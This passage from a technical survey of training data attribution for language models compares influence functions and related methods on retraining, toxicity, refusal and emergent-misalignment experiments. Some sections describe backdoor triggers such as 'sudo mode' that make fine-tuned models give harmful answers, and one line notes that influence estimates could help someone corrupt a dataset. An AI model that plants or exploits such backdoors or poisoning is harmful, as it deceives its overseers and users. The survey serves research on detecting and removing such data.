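- **Starting point:** leave-one-out retraining starts from random parameters, but the formula describes changes near the finished model. A network with many solutions may settle on a different one after retraining.
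- **Damping:** the damping term penalises movement away from the current parameters. Retraining has no such penalty.
- **Unfinished training:** if the original run stopped early, training to the end without an example also measures the effect of training for longer.
- **Linear approximation:** the formula extends a slope measured at full weight down to zero weight.
- **Solver error:** software only approximates the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient.

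Damping, unfinished training and the starting point caused most of the mismatch in every model studied. For most networks, the other two errors were at least ten times smaller.

Comparing an unfinished training run with a finished one can misstate a training example's influence. Suppose a model is learning the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, and training stops after ten steps, when its estimate is 2.61. Training to the end without the 10 gives 2, an apparent change of −0.61. But training to the end with all four points would have given 4, so removing the 10 actually changes the result by −2.

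Influence functions closely match a different quantity, which Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. To compute it for the removal of *z*, start from the parameters $\theta^s$ where training stopped and minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) \;-\; \frac{1}{N} L(z, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2$$

*D* measures how far the prediction on each training example has moved from the original one. The minus sign before the loss on *z* favours a model that gets *z* wrong, while the other terms penalise other changes. The result is the trained model, adjusted to unlearn *z* while changing as little else as possible.

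Bae and colleagues argue that this is enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. It is less suitable for predicting what a new model would learn from a different dataset, which data selection requires. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the inner workings of models, also describes the original form of influence functions as performing poorly in practice.

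### Poor results on fine-tuned language models

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested three gradient-based methods on 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models fine-tuned with LoRA. DataInf and LiSSA approximate the inverse Hessian, while a "Hessian-free" method leaves it out and multiplies the gradients directly. The baseline, RepSim, compares the model's internal activations at the last token of two texts, without using gradients.

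They set three tasks, each with a known category of examples to find:

- **Harmful data:** the training set mixes 20 harmful instructions and answers with harmless ones. Given a harmful answer from the fine-tuned model, the method should rank a harmful training example first.
- **Classes:** each test example belongs to a class, such as an emotion or a type of arithmetic problem, and the top training example should belong to the same one.
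- **Backdoors:** some training instructions end in a trigger phrase such as "sudo mode", which makes the model give harmful answers. The top example should contain the same trigger as the test example.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which Llama 2's top-ranked example was from the right category.

| Task | Hessian-free | LiSSA | DataInf | RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 20 of 40 examples | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
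| Harmful data, 20 of 250 examples | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Five emotions | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Ten sentence transformations | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Ten types of arithmetic problem | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Backdoor, one trigger | 72.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 100 |
| Backdoor, five triggers | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

RepSim's lead is smaller when the goal is to find every harmful example. With 20 harmful examples among 250, the 20 that RepSim ranked highest included about half of the harmful ones for Llama 2 and 16% for Mistral.

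Li and colleagues name three causes of the failures. The first is error in the inverse Hessian. Fine-tuned models have little curvature in most directions, so the damping term dominates, and multiplying by the inverse does little more than rescale the gradient. This would explain why LiSSA and the Hessian-free method gave almost identical results. The argument doesn't apply to the few directions where the curvature is much larger than the damping, which could still matter if the gradients are large there.

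They also point to uncertain convergence. During fine-tuning, the accuracy of the gradient-based methods fluctuated from checkpoint to checkpoint, while RepSim's stayed high.

Their last explanation is that changes in parameters don't reliably reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved Llama 2's parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data raised the success rate of harmful requests, by about 91 percentage points. This is weak evidence against influence functions, because they multiply the parameter change by the gradient of the behaviour and so depend on the direction of the change as well as its length.

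A larger problem is that the tests assume examples from the right category are the most influential. If 20 harmful examples all teach the same thing, removing any one may change little, so a low score for each could be correct. RepSim looks for similar texts, so a test based on shared categories favours it. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by fine-tuning new models on the examples each method had selected. RepSim's selections gave better models for emotions and sentence transformations, and all the methods did about equally well on arithmetic. The gradient-based rankings were therefore less useful on two of the three datasets, whatever the true influence of each example.

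### Near-perfect predictions with MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom report much better results for MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run. When they removed random sets of 1% of the training data, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B. The best existing method scored 0.25 on the image classifier, and no existing method did better than chance on Gemma-2B. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes well, whereas predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC had the wrong order of magnitude.

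These results don't contradict those of Li and colleagues, because Ilyas and Engstrom measure success by comparing predictions with actual retraining instead of category labels. They also compute the derivative exactly, while DataInf and LiSSA approximate it from the finished model.

Another difference is that they fix every source of randomness. For a dataset with weights *w*, the expected squared error of a prediction $\hat f(w)$ is

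$$\big(\hat f(w) - \mathbb{E}[f(w)]\big)^2 + \text{Var}[f(w)]$$

The variance comes from random starting parameters and data order, so no attribution method can remove it. Suppose removing some documents raises the loss by 0.01 on average, but the loss varies by 0.02 between runs on the same data. Even a perfect estimate of the average effect would often be wrong about a single run. Fixing the starting parameters and data order reduces the variance to zero and makes the effect on that run predictable.

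The fixed setting is harder for TRAK and EK-FAC, which don't model one particular data order. Their scores are low partly because they weren't designed for this setting. A researcher who wants the average effect can run MAGIC with several random seeds and average the results, but each seed requires another training run and another backward pass.

MAGIC's near-perfect scores also apply only to small changes to the data. Accuracy fell as the share of removed data rose to 20%.

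### Where the errors come from

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured the sources of error in methods that follow an example through training. To find the true effect, they left the example out of a single training step and repeated the rest of the run unchanged. They group the errors into three categories:

- **Configuration:** the formula assumes a different training procedure from the real one, such as the wrong optimiser or data order.
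- **Algorithm:** the calculation takes shortcuts, mainly a first-order approximation that treats the effects of small changes as linear.
- **System:** rounding and variation in GPU calculations can make two otherwise identical runs differ. This also affects retraining, and they found it small compared with the total error.

The main configuration error is the wrong optimiser. Many attribution formulas assume plain gradient descent, in which a parameter moves in proportion to its gradient. Most modern models use AdamW, which keeps a running average *m* of recent gradients and a running average *v* of their squares. Apart from weight decay and some small corrections, its update is

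$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}$$

Suppose one parameter's gradients are usually around 1 and another's are around 0.01. Plain gradient descent moves the first parameter 100 times further, but AdamW moves both by about the same amount. A formula based on plain gradient descent therefore badly underestimates the effects that pass through the second parameter.

Removing an example also changes *m* and *v*, which then affect later updates. Deng and colleagues propose AdamW-influence, which starts with the small change in the gradient and tracks its effect on the parameters and both averages until training ends. The table shows the Spearman correlation between the estimated and true effects.

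| Model | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Small image network | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small image network | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |

Correcting the optimiser improved the estimates in every case, but with a correlation of 0.28, the ranking was still mostly wrong. Nearly all the remaining error came from the first-order approximation.

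A single parameter trained with plain gradient descent shows why high learning rates make this error worse. If removing an example creates a gap δ between two runs, then one step with learning rate η turns the gap into

$$\delta - \eta\left(H\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}c\,\delta^2\right)$$

Here *H* is the curvature and *c* is the rate at which the curvature changes. Higher powers of δ are left out. The first-order formula keeps *H*δ and drops ½*c*δ². The initial gap is proportional to η, so the dropped amount, ½η*c*δ², is proportional to η³. The error relative to the gap is proportional to η², so a learning rate ten times higher makes the relative error in each step about 100 times larger.

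Influence estimates are less accurate over long training runs because each later step can add an error, which the steps after it carry forward. In the image networks, AdamW-influence ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly when only a few training steps remained, even at the highest learning rate. It was less accurate for examples used earlier in training.

Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that indicates, without any retraining, which estimates are likely to be wrong. Its values correlated with the actual size of the errors at 0.83 to 0.89 in the image networks. They did not test it on a language model.

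These results suggest that estimating influence over a whole pretraining run is especially difficult, since pretraining takes many more steps than fine-tuning and usually uses higher learning rates. The study's largest model had about a billion parameters, and the researchers only fine-tuned it. Their test also removes a document from just one step, although a document that appears in several epochs affects the model each time.

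### Why individual influences don't add up

Suppose two copies of a document are in the training set, and a model's chance of answering a question correctly depends on how many copies remain:

| Copies in the training set | Probability of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.05 |

Removing either copy alone lowers the probability by 0.05, so adding the two effects predicts a fall of 0.10. But removing both copies lowers it by 0.80.

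An influence function does not reveal this. It uses gradients from the finished model, and if that model already predicts the text well, its gradient on both copies is close to zero. A datamodel fitted to random halves of the data would estimate each copy's effect as (0.05 + 0.75)/2 = 0.40, because the other copy is present half the time (0.05) and missing half the time (0.75). Both 0.05 and 0.40 are valid, because a document's influence depends on what else is in the training set.

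Documents that only work together cause the opposite error. If one document defines a term and another applies it, and the model needs both to answer, removing either could lower the probability by the full 0.80. The sum of the two effects would be a fall of 1.60, which is impossible.

Even without such dependence on wording or facts, adding up the effects of removing single examples can give a wrong estimate of the effect of removing them together. The mean of 1, 2, 3, 10 and 10 is 5.2. Removing one 10 lowers it by 1.2, so adding the effects for both 10s gives 2.4, but removing both actually lowers it by 3.2. The influence function predicts a fall of only 1.92 for removing both.

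Influence estimates can still be useful for ranking groups of training examples. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang et al., 2019) compared the predicted and actual effects of many kinds of groups in real datasets. The two correlated well, even when the predicted effect sizes were very inaccurate. The paper's theoretical analysis shows that this correlation depends on properties of the data and need not hold in general.

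Dagli and colleagues note that both gradient-based methods and those that compare internal representations assume that the effects of individual training examples add up. Tests that remove random documents can easily miss cases where they don't. If a test removes a random 1% of the data, both copies of a duplicated document disappear in only about one subset in 10,000. MAGIC's high scores when 1% of the data is removed are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a developer removed every document on a topic.

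### Accuracy on practical tasks

Since the LDS is impractical for large language models, *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) benchmarks attribution methods on the practical tasks of selecting data, finding unsafe training examples and tracing facts.

In the safety task, fewer than 100 unsafe examples are hidden among 10,000 harmless conversations. A harder version adds examples in which the assistant refuses an unsafe request. These resemble the unsafe examples in style, but a developer would want to keep them. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above every safe example.

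For the factual task, Jiao and colleagues changed names in the training documents, for example replacing Microsoft with Google. This creates consistent but false facts and makes it harder to find the right documents by matching words. The score is the share of relevant documents that rank in the top 50.

| Test | BM25 | Activation similarity | Gradient product | Gradient cosine | LESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
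| Unsafe examples, 1B model | – | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| The same with refusals added | – | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Facts, 1B model | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Unsafe examples, 8B model | – | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| The same with refusals added | – | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Facts, 8B model | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

The 1B and 8B models are both from the Llama 3 family. LESS compares gradients after adjusting them for the Adam optimiser. EK-FAC scored 0.61, 0.33 and 0.49 on the three tests with the 1B model, but Jiao and colleagues could not scale it to the 8B model in this benchmark.

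No method was best in every case. Comparing the directions of gradients usually worked better than multiplying the raw gradients. Activation similarity found unsafe examples better than the gradient methods did, but its advantage for the 8B model mostly disappeared when the training set included refusals. WildGuard, a separate classifier trained to recognise unsafe text, scored 0.83 without refusals and 0.82 with them. A developer who only wants to remove unsafe text may therefore not need attribution.

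Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution methods trace facts better than simpler methods do. Attribution clearly beat keyword search, but for the 8B model it barely beat activation similarity, another simple method: gradient cosine, an attribution method, found 62.6% of the relevant documents and activation similarity found 62.5%. The retraining experiments are stronger evidence of influence than these retrieval scores, and in them, removing documents chosen by attribution methods changed the models' factual answers the most.

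In the pretraining selection test, all the methods beat random selection, but by at most about one percentage point. A classifier for educational value, which needs little compute, was among the best.

### Do the methods agree with each other?

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) directly compares 12 attribution methods, which use gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model or word overlap. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven base models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets. For each combination of model and dataset, they scored 1,000 random documents with every method.

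Methods that used different kinds of information mostly gave different results. The rank correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based scores was negligible. The results were similar across base models and datasets, so this probably isn't an accident of one experiment.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods were of the same kind. When they were of different kinds, accuracy exceeded 65% only between word overlap and embeddings.

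Surprisingly, gradient methods with and without the Hessian predicted each other's pairwise choices well, although their rank correlation was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth interpret this as agreement about individual pairs without agreement about the whole ranking. Another explanation seems more likely. For a given query, the share of random pairs on which two rankings agree determines Kendall's τ, a standard rank correlation:

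$$\tau = 2 \times \text{(share of pairs in agreement)} - 1$$

Agreement on 75% of pairs means τ = 0.5, which is not negligible. But the researchers fitted a separate prediction rule for each query, and each rule could either keep a method's order or reverse it. If two methods agree on 75% of pairs for one query and 25% for another, the rules predict 75% of pairs correctly for both queries, but the average τ is zero. Predictability may therefore be high even when the methods give opposite rankings for some queries.

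A fast method should replace a slower one only if both use the same kind of information. But agreement between two methods doesn't establish that either is accurate, because they can share an error. The study compared the methods with each other and not with retraining.

### Influence changes during training

A single score per document can also hide how the document's influence changes during training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to list the features of animals and plants. It learned to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. At first, training on "dog" helped the network learn about sparrows because both are animals. When the network began to separate mammals from birds, training on "dog" hindered its learning about sparrows.

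Bayesian influence functions, an exact mathematical analysis and leave-one-out retraining all showed this reversal. In another test, the researchers removed an example only during short periods of training. Removing it changed the network's loss most in the period when its estimated influence peaked.

Their theory treats such a transition as uncertainty between an old solution *U*, with probability π, and a new one *V*. If μ is the average loss on an example under each solution, the transition adds this term to the covariance between the losses on examples *i* and *j*:

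$$\pi(1-\pi)\,(\mu_{i,U} - \mu_{i,V})\,(\mu_{j,U} - \mu_{j,V})$$

The factor π(1 − π) is 0.25 when the two solutions are equally likely and 0.09 when one has a probability of 90%. Influence can therefore peak midway through a transition, especially between examples on which the two solutions differ most. The theory describes an idealised form of Bayesian learning, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that its connection to ordinary gradient descent is incomplete.

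They found similar changes in the Pythia language models. Opening and closing brackets and similar symbols helped the model learn about each other very early in training, but this relationship soon reversed as the model learned to tell them apart. The influence between tokens in repeated patterns began to grow after about 128 steps, kept growing for about 30,000 steps and then declined. Earlier research found that Pythia models learn to continue such patterns during the same period.

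A smaller language model developed this ability faster when repeated patterns were given more weight just as the ability began to form. Giving them more weight earlier helped much less. A score from the finished model could miss this effect. Methods that add up an example's effects over the whole run could also miss it, because an early helpful effect and a later harmful one can cancel. The total may correctly predict the final result without showing the example's role in an important stage.

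### What is known about the largest models

The size of a model in an attribution study can be misleading, because researchers often estimate influence in models much larger than those they can retrain to check the estimates.

| Study or method | Largest model | Training data studied | Evidence of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence | About 1 billion parameters | Fine-tuning | Repeating training with an example left out of one step |
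| STRIDE | 32 billion (individual answers) | Pretraining | LDS, for models of up to 1.38 billion parameters |
| MAGIC | 2 billion | Fine-tuning with LoRA | Retraining without random subsets |
| Li and colleagues | 7 billion | Fine-tuning with LoRA | Category labels; fine-tuning on selected examples |
| Jiao and colleagues | 8 billion | Fine-tuning | Category labels; some retraining |
| Grosse and colleagues | 52 billion | Pretraining | No retraining |

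The study by Grosse and colleagues and the later speed test on a model with 110 billion parameters show that researchers can compute influence estimates for very large models. They do not show that these estimates predict the results of retraining.

No published study appears to have tested whether influence estimates predict the results of repeating a frontier model's pretraining with different data. It is also unclear whether accuracy improves or worsens with model size. Basu and colleagues found that wider networks gave worse estimates, but MAGIC was about as accurate for Gemma-2B as for a small image classifier. The two studies used methods and tests that were too different to reveal a trend.

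Frontier models also go through several stages of training, including reinforcement learning, in which the model generates some of its own training data. Removing a pretraining document could therefore change the data the model later generates and learns from. Deng and colleagues list reinforcement learning among the settings in which their error analysis still needs testing.

A developer with a saved checkpoint could partially test the estimates by replaying the last 1% of pretraining with and without a group of documents. Each replay would use about 1% of the original run's compute. But this would only measure the influence of data used near the end of pretraining, where Deng and colleagues found the estimates most accurate, so a good result would not show that estimates for earlier documents are reliable.

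## Can attribution find the data behind an unwanted behaviour, and does changing that data help?

A developer whose model gives toxic or false answers has two tasks: diagnosis, which is finding the training examples that led to the behaviour, and repair, which is changing the data so that a retrained model behaves better without losing other abilities. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. For example, deleting a document that taught the model a false claim doesn't help if other documents repeat it. A developer can also fix a behaviour by adding data unrelated to its original cause.

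### Matching text and influential text

Suppose a model names the wrong inventor of a machine. Deleting the documents that OLMoTrace matches to the answer might not fix the error, because those documents didn't necessarily cause it. Chang and colleagues found that many of the passages that most influence a model's answer never state the fact, so deleting the most influential passages could remove harmless text about inventors.

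Word matching is less useful for tracing a writing style. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained one small model on Wikipedia abstracts and another on literary texts. Their method slightly trains one copy of a model to make a generated text more likely and another copy to make it less likely, then looks for the training passages whose losses differ most between the copies.

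They tested the 20 highest-ranked passages with a single further training step, as Chang and colleagues had done. For Wikipedia, the probability of the generated text changed by an average of 68% with keyword search and 77% with the new method. For literature, it changed by 104% with keyword search, 471% with the new method and 43% with random passages. In a small retraining test on four literary outputs, deleting the passages chosen by the new method raised the loss on those outputs more than deleting the keyword matches did.

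### IF-Guide: from documents to tokens

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tested whether attribution can find the training data behind toxic output and whether deleting that data reduces toxicity. They trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on a billion tokens of web text. They used EK-FAC to estimate how much each document raised the probability of a set of toxic sentences, then deleted the highest-scoring documents and retrained from scratch. Deleting up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half reduced it by 33%, but perplexity on ordinary text rose by 21%, and accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by 13%.

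A document's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, so a harmless document can outrank one that contains a short toxic passage. Suppose a forum thread has 1,990 harmless tokens scoring 0.005 each and a ten-token insult scoring 0.5 per token, for a total of 14.95. A harmless article with 2,000 tokens scoring 0.01 each totals 20 and ranks higher. Deleting the thread to remove the insult would also discard the 1,990 harmless tokens.

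IF-Guide, the researchers' alternative, works as follows:

1. Average the gradients for many toxic sentences and subtract the average for non-toxic ones. This lowers the scores of common words and punctuation, which help the model to predict any text.
2. Give each training token its own influence score.
3. Take the highest-scoring 1% of tokens. Rank documents by how many of these tokens they contain and how high the scores are, so that isolated outliers come last.
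4. Go down the ranking, selecting these tokens and one neighbour on each side, until the selection reaches 2% of the training set.
5. Train a new model that learns to predict the other tokens and to avoid predicting the selected ones.

If *T* is the set of selected tokens and $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to token *j*, the new loss is

$$-\sum_{j \notin T} \log p_j + \lambda \sum_{j \in T} \log p_j$$

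The first term is the usual loss. The second has the opposite sign, so minimising the loss makes the selected tokens less likely. Setting λ to 0 removes those tokens from the loss, and the researchers used λ = 1.

They generated 25 continuations of each prompt and scored each continuation for toxicity with a classifier. The maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25, averaged over all prompts. The toxicity rate is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. For Pythia-160M, IF-Guide cut the maximum toxicity from 0.557 to 0.101 and the rate from 56% to 5%. Across the four models they trained from scratch, both measures fell by a factor of 4 to 10.

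The change of unit explains only part of this. Results for the 410-million-parameter model separate the choice of tokens from the penalty:

| Training method | Maximum toxicity | Toxicity rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.57 | 58% | 20.8 |
| Replace documents that a classifier marks as toxic | 0.36 | 33% | 20.6 |
| Ignore the selected tokens | 0.30 | 26% | 20.8 |
| Penalise the selected tokens | 0.14 | 9% | 21.9 |

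Ignoring 2% of tokens roughly halved toxicity with almost no loss of fluency, a much better result than deleting half the documents gave for the smaller model. The penalty then halved maximum toxicity again, but it does more than remove an influence, because it teaches the model to avoid certain words.

The penalty also raised perplexity more in larger models. For Llama 3.2-1B, perplexity rose from 17.8 to 23.0, or 29%, which Coalson and colleagues attribute to the small training set. Applying IF-Guide during further training of an existing model still cut maximum toxicity by a factor of 3 to 5, with almost no effect on fluency.

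The same toxicity classifier identified the toxic sentences and measured the results, which may favour the method. With a different classifier, designed for implicit toxicity such as stereotyping, the reductions were only two- to threefold. The method is also sensitive to its settings. Adding two neighbouring tokens on each side instead of one raised the toxicity rate from 9% to 45%, and a penalty stronger than λ = 1 made models repeat tokens indefinitely.

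### Concept Influence

Influence functions often use the probability of one particular answer as the behaviour. The answer contains incidental details as well as the trait under investigation, so training examples that share only the details can get high scores. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the answer's probability with

$$f(\theta) = v \cdot a(x; \theta)$$

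Here *a* is the list of the model's internal activations at one layer for a test input *x*, and *v* is a direction in activation space that represents a concept. One way to find *v* is to train a probe, a simple classifier that separates, for example, activations for malicious answers from those for ordinary ones. The rest of the influence formula stays the same.

In one example, a model gave violent advice about revenge and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. The ordinary influence function pointed to training data about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence pointed to data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

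The main experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four datasets. Half of each dataset was normal, and the other half contained objectionable opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mathematical mistakes. They ranked the examples by their estimated effect on an "evil" trait, removed the highest-ranked ones, retrained the model, and had a language model score its answers from 0 to 100.

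Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the trait, and Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training only on the most influential examples strengthened it. Models trained on the full insecure-code dataset had an evil score of about 1, compared with about 10 for those trained on a small subset selected by influence.

Concept Influence is no faster than an ordinary influence function. The speedup of more than 20 times comes from an approximation called Vector Filter:

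| Method | Calculation for each training example | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Gradients and curvature, for a test answer | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | Gradients and curvature, for a concept direction | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection Difference | *v* · (activations for the training answer − activations for the model's own answer) | 142 seconds |
| Vector Filter | *v* · activations for the training answer | 57 seconds |

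The first two times don't include the initial curvature calculation. Projection Difference leaves out the curvature and simplifies how a change in activations relates to a change in parameters. Vector Filter also omits the model's own answer, so it can't measure whether the training example would teach the model anything new.

Both approximations work well when the fine-tuning data resembles the unwanted behaviour, as objectionable opinions do. They are much less reliable under distribution shift, when the data and the behaviour come from different domains. On the dataset of mathematical mistakes, Vector Filter sometimes failed to identify the harmful examples at all. A wrong sum probably doesn't produce activations that look malicious, even if training on many of them makes the model malicious.

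The researchers also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations. Fine-tuning on all the data raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but it also raised its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. The lower evil score may partly come from training on less data, because the evil score generally rose with the amount of data.

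### Behaviours with no removable source

In the emergent misalignment experiments, researchers put a distinct set of bad examples into the data. An unwanted behaviour in a real model may not have such a clear source. Rosser and Lee compared the two situations in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They first mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, removed the 6,000 highest-ranked examples and retrained the model.

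| Ranking method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activation changes | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97% | 0% |

EK-FAC found slightly more of the risky examples than the activation method, but deleting the examples it selected left twice as many misaligned answers. The share of bad examples a method finds is therefore an unreliable guide to how well deletion will work. Some bad examples may have a larger effect than others, and it may also matter which ordinary conversations are deleted.

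Rosser and Lee then looked for the sources of seven behaviours that appear when OLMo 3 7B learns to act as an assistant, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling users that their feelings are valid. From a set of about 25,000 examples, they removed the 10% or 25% ranked highest for each behaviour, then fine-tuned again with LoRA. At 10%, no method did meaningfully better than random deletion on most behaviours, and removing 25% helped little more. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with words such as "feeling" or "concern", but deleting 10% of all examples didn't make the model validate feelings any less.

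Refusal of harmful requests was the main exception. Deleting the examples selected by the probe or the language-model judge reduced refusal. Fine-tuning only on coding problems gave the model most of the other behaviours to some degree, but didn't increase refusal. Adding the selected refusal examples to the coding data brought refusal back. Together, the deletion and addition tests are good evidence that training on these examples causes refusal.

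The researchers suggest that the model already had most of the other behaviours before fine-tuning, as part of a general assistant character, and that almost any assistant data brings them out. In that case, no small set of fine-tuning examples is responsible. In support of this, filtering worked somewhat better when they started from an earlier version of the model, which had seen less assistant-like text. But their experiment used only 1% of the full fine-tuning dataset, so the behaviours may arise differently in the released model.

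### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

Deletion may also fail because it is a weak way to change what a model learns. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three changes to the same influential fine-tuning examples: deleting them, doubling their weight, and keeping each instruction but replacing the answer. The target behaviour was abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to select 2.5% of the data for each of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

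Deleting or upweighting the attributed examples had small, unstable effects on abstention, sometimes in the wrong direction, and other weights gave no consistent pattern. Rewriting the answers in these examples as abstentions made the models abstain more, and rewriting them as direct answers made the models abstain less. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples.

The researchers repeated the experiment on safety refusals with OLMo 2 7B. The table shows its score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, after changes to the training examples that supposedly encourage refusal most. A higher score means safer behaviour. The model scored 0.841 when trained on the unmodified data.

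| Change | Examples chosen by influence | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to encourage compliance | 0.416 | 0.631 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.806 |

Doubling the weight of these examples made the model less safe, although the estimates implied it would make the model safer. Deleting them lowered the score slightly, but deleting random examples lowered it more. Rewriting the selected examples to encourage refusal had little room to improve the score on this benchmark. On another set of harmful requests, it raised the score from 0.792 to 0.880, while rewriting random examples gave 0.795.

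Rewritten answers can teach the model something new, so the success of rewriting doesn't confirm that the original answers caused the behaviour. But rewriting the selected examples worked better than rewriting random ones, which suggests that influence scores can find instructions where a new answer has an unusually large effect on the target behaviour. In the abstention experiments, the effect of rewriting the selected examples was also concentrated on the kinds of question used to select them, while rewriting random examples affected other kinds relatively more. Luo and colleagues also tried selecting the examples whose activations most strongly indicated an unanswerable question. Rewriting these to encourage abstention worked much less well, probably because many of the original answers were already abstentions.

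The safety gains came with a lower score on XSTest, which checks for unnecessary refusals. The score fell from 0.516 to 0.252 when the rewritten answers encouraged refusal. The researchers attribute this to over-refusal, but rewriting the same examples to encourage compliance also gave 0.252, so over-refusal can't be the whole explanation.

Someone who wants to corrupt a dataset could also use influence estimates to choose which examples to alter, a risk that Matlin and colleagues mention.

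### Removing a capability before training

Deleting data should work better if the model hasn't already learned the same thing elsewhere. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep models from learning medicine, a safe substitute for dangerous subjects, while preserving related knowledge such as biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on FineWeb-Edu.

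They selected tokens by topic, without estimating influence. To label the tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features that people can often interpret. They marked tokens that strongly activated several medical features, then extended the marks to neighbouring tokens so that the filter would catch all of "insert the catheter", not just "catheter". They trained a classifier with 224 million parameters on these labels and ran it on the full training set. The classifier reads the text on both sides of a token, which helps it tell a medical virus from a computer virus.

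They compared three ways to filter the data:

- **Document filtering** removes every document that a classifier considers medical.
- **Loss masking** lets the model read medical tokens but doesn't train it to predict them.
- **Token removal** also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did. The reason is similar to the one in IF-Guide. A long article about farming may contain two sentences about food poisoning, and a document filter must either keep those sentences or discard the whole article.

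The effect grew with model size. For the largest model, token removal gave a compute slowdown of over 7,000 on medical text, meaning that a model trained on unfiltered data could reach the same medical loss with 1/7,000 of the compute. Document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30. The experiments covered only about a 100-fold range of compute, so the 7,000 figure seems to depend on extrapolating below the smallest model. But the largest filtered models also scored near chance on two medical exams, and they did not do noticeably worse in subjects outside biology and medicine.

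Filtering also made the knowledge harder to restore. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with token removal needed about 13 times as much medical text as the RMU model to regain normal performance. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* reports a similar result for biological risks. Models trained without the relevant data improved after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of expert-selected papers, but remained noticeably weaker than unfiltered models.

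A model that knows little about a topic can still learn to refuse questions about it. After refusal training, the model with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely refused ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Even a small increase in the classifier's labelling errors made token filtering much less effective. Removing more tokens can compensate for a poor classifier, but it also weakens the model's other abilities. Some text may teach a capability without mentioning its subject, and a topic classifier would miss it. Rathi and Radford suggest that influence estimates might find such text, but they didn't test this. They also warn that the trend with model size could reverse, because a much larger model might learn from the few examples the filter misses or from documents it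 reads while answering a question.

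## Does selecting data by estimated influence beat cheaper methods?

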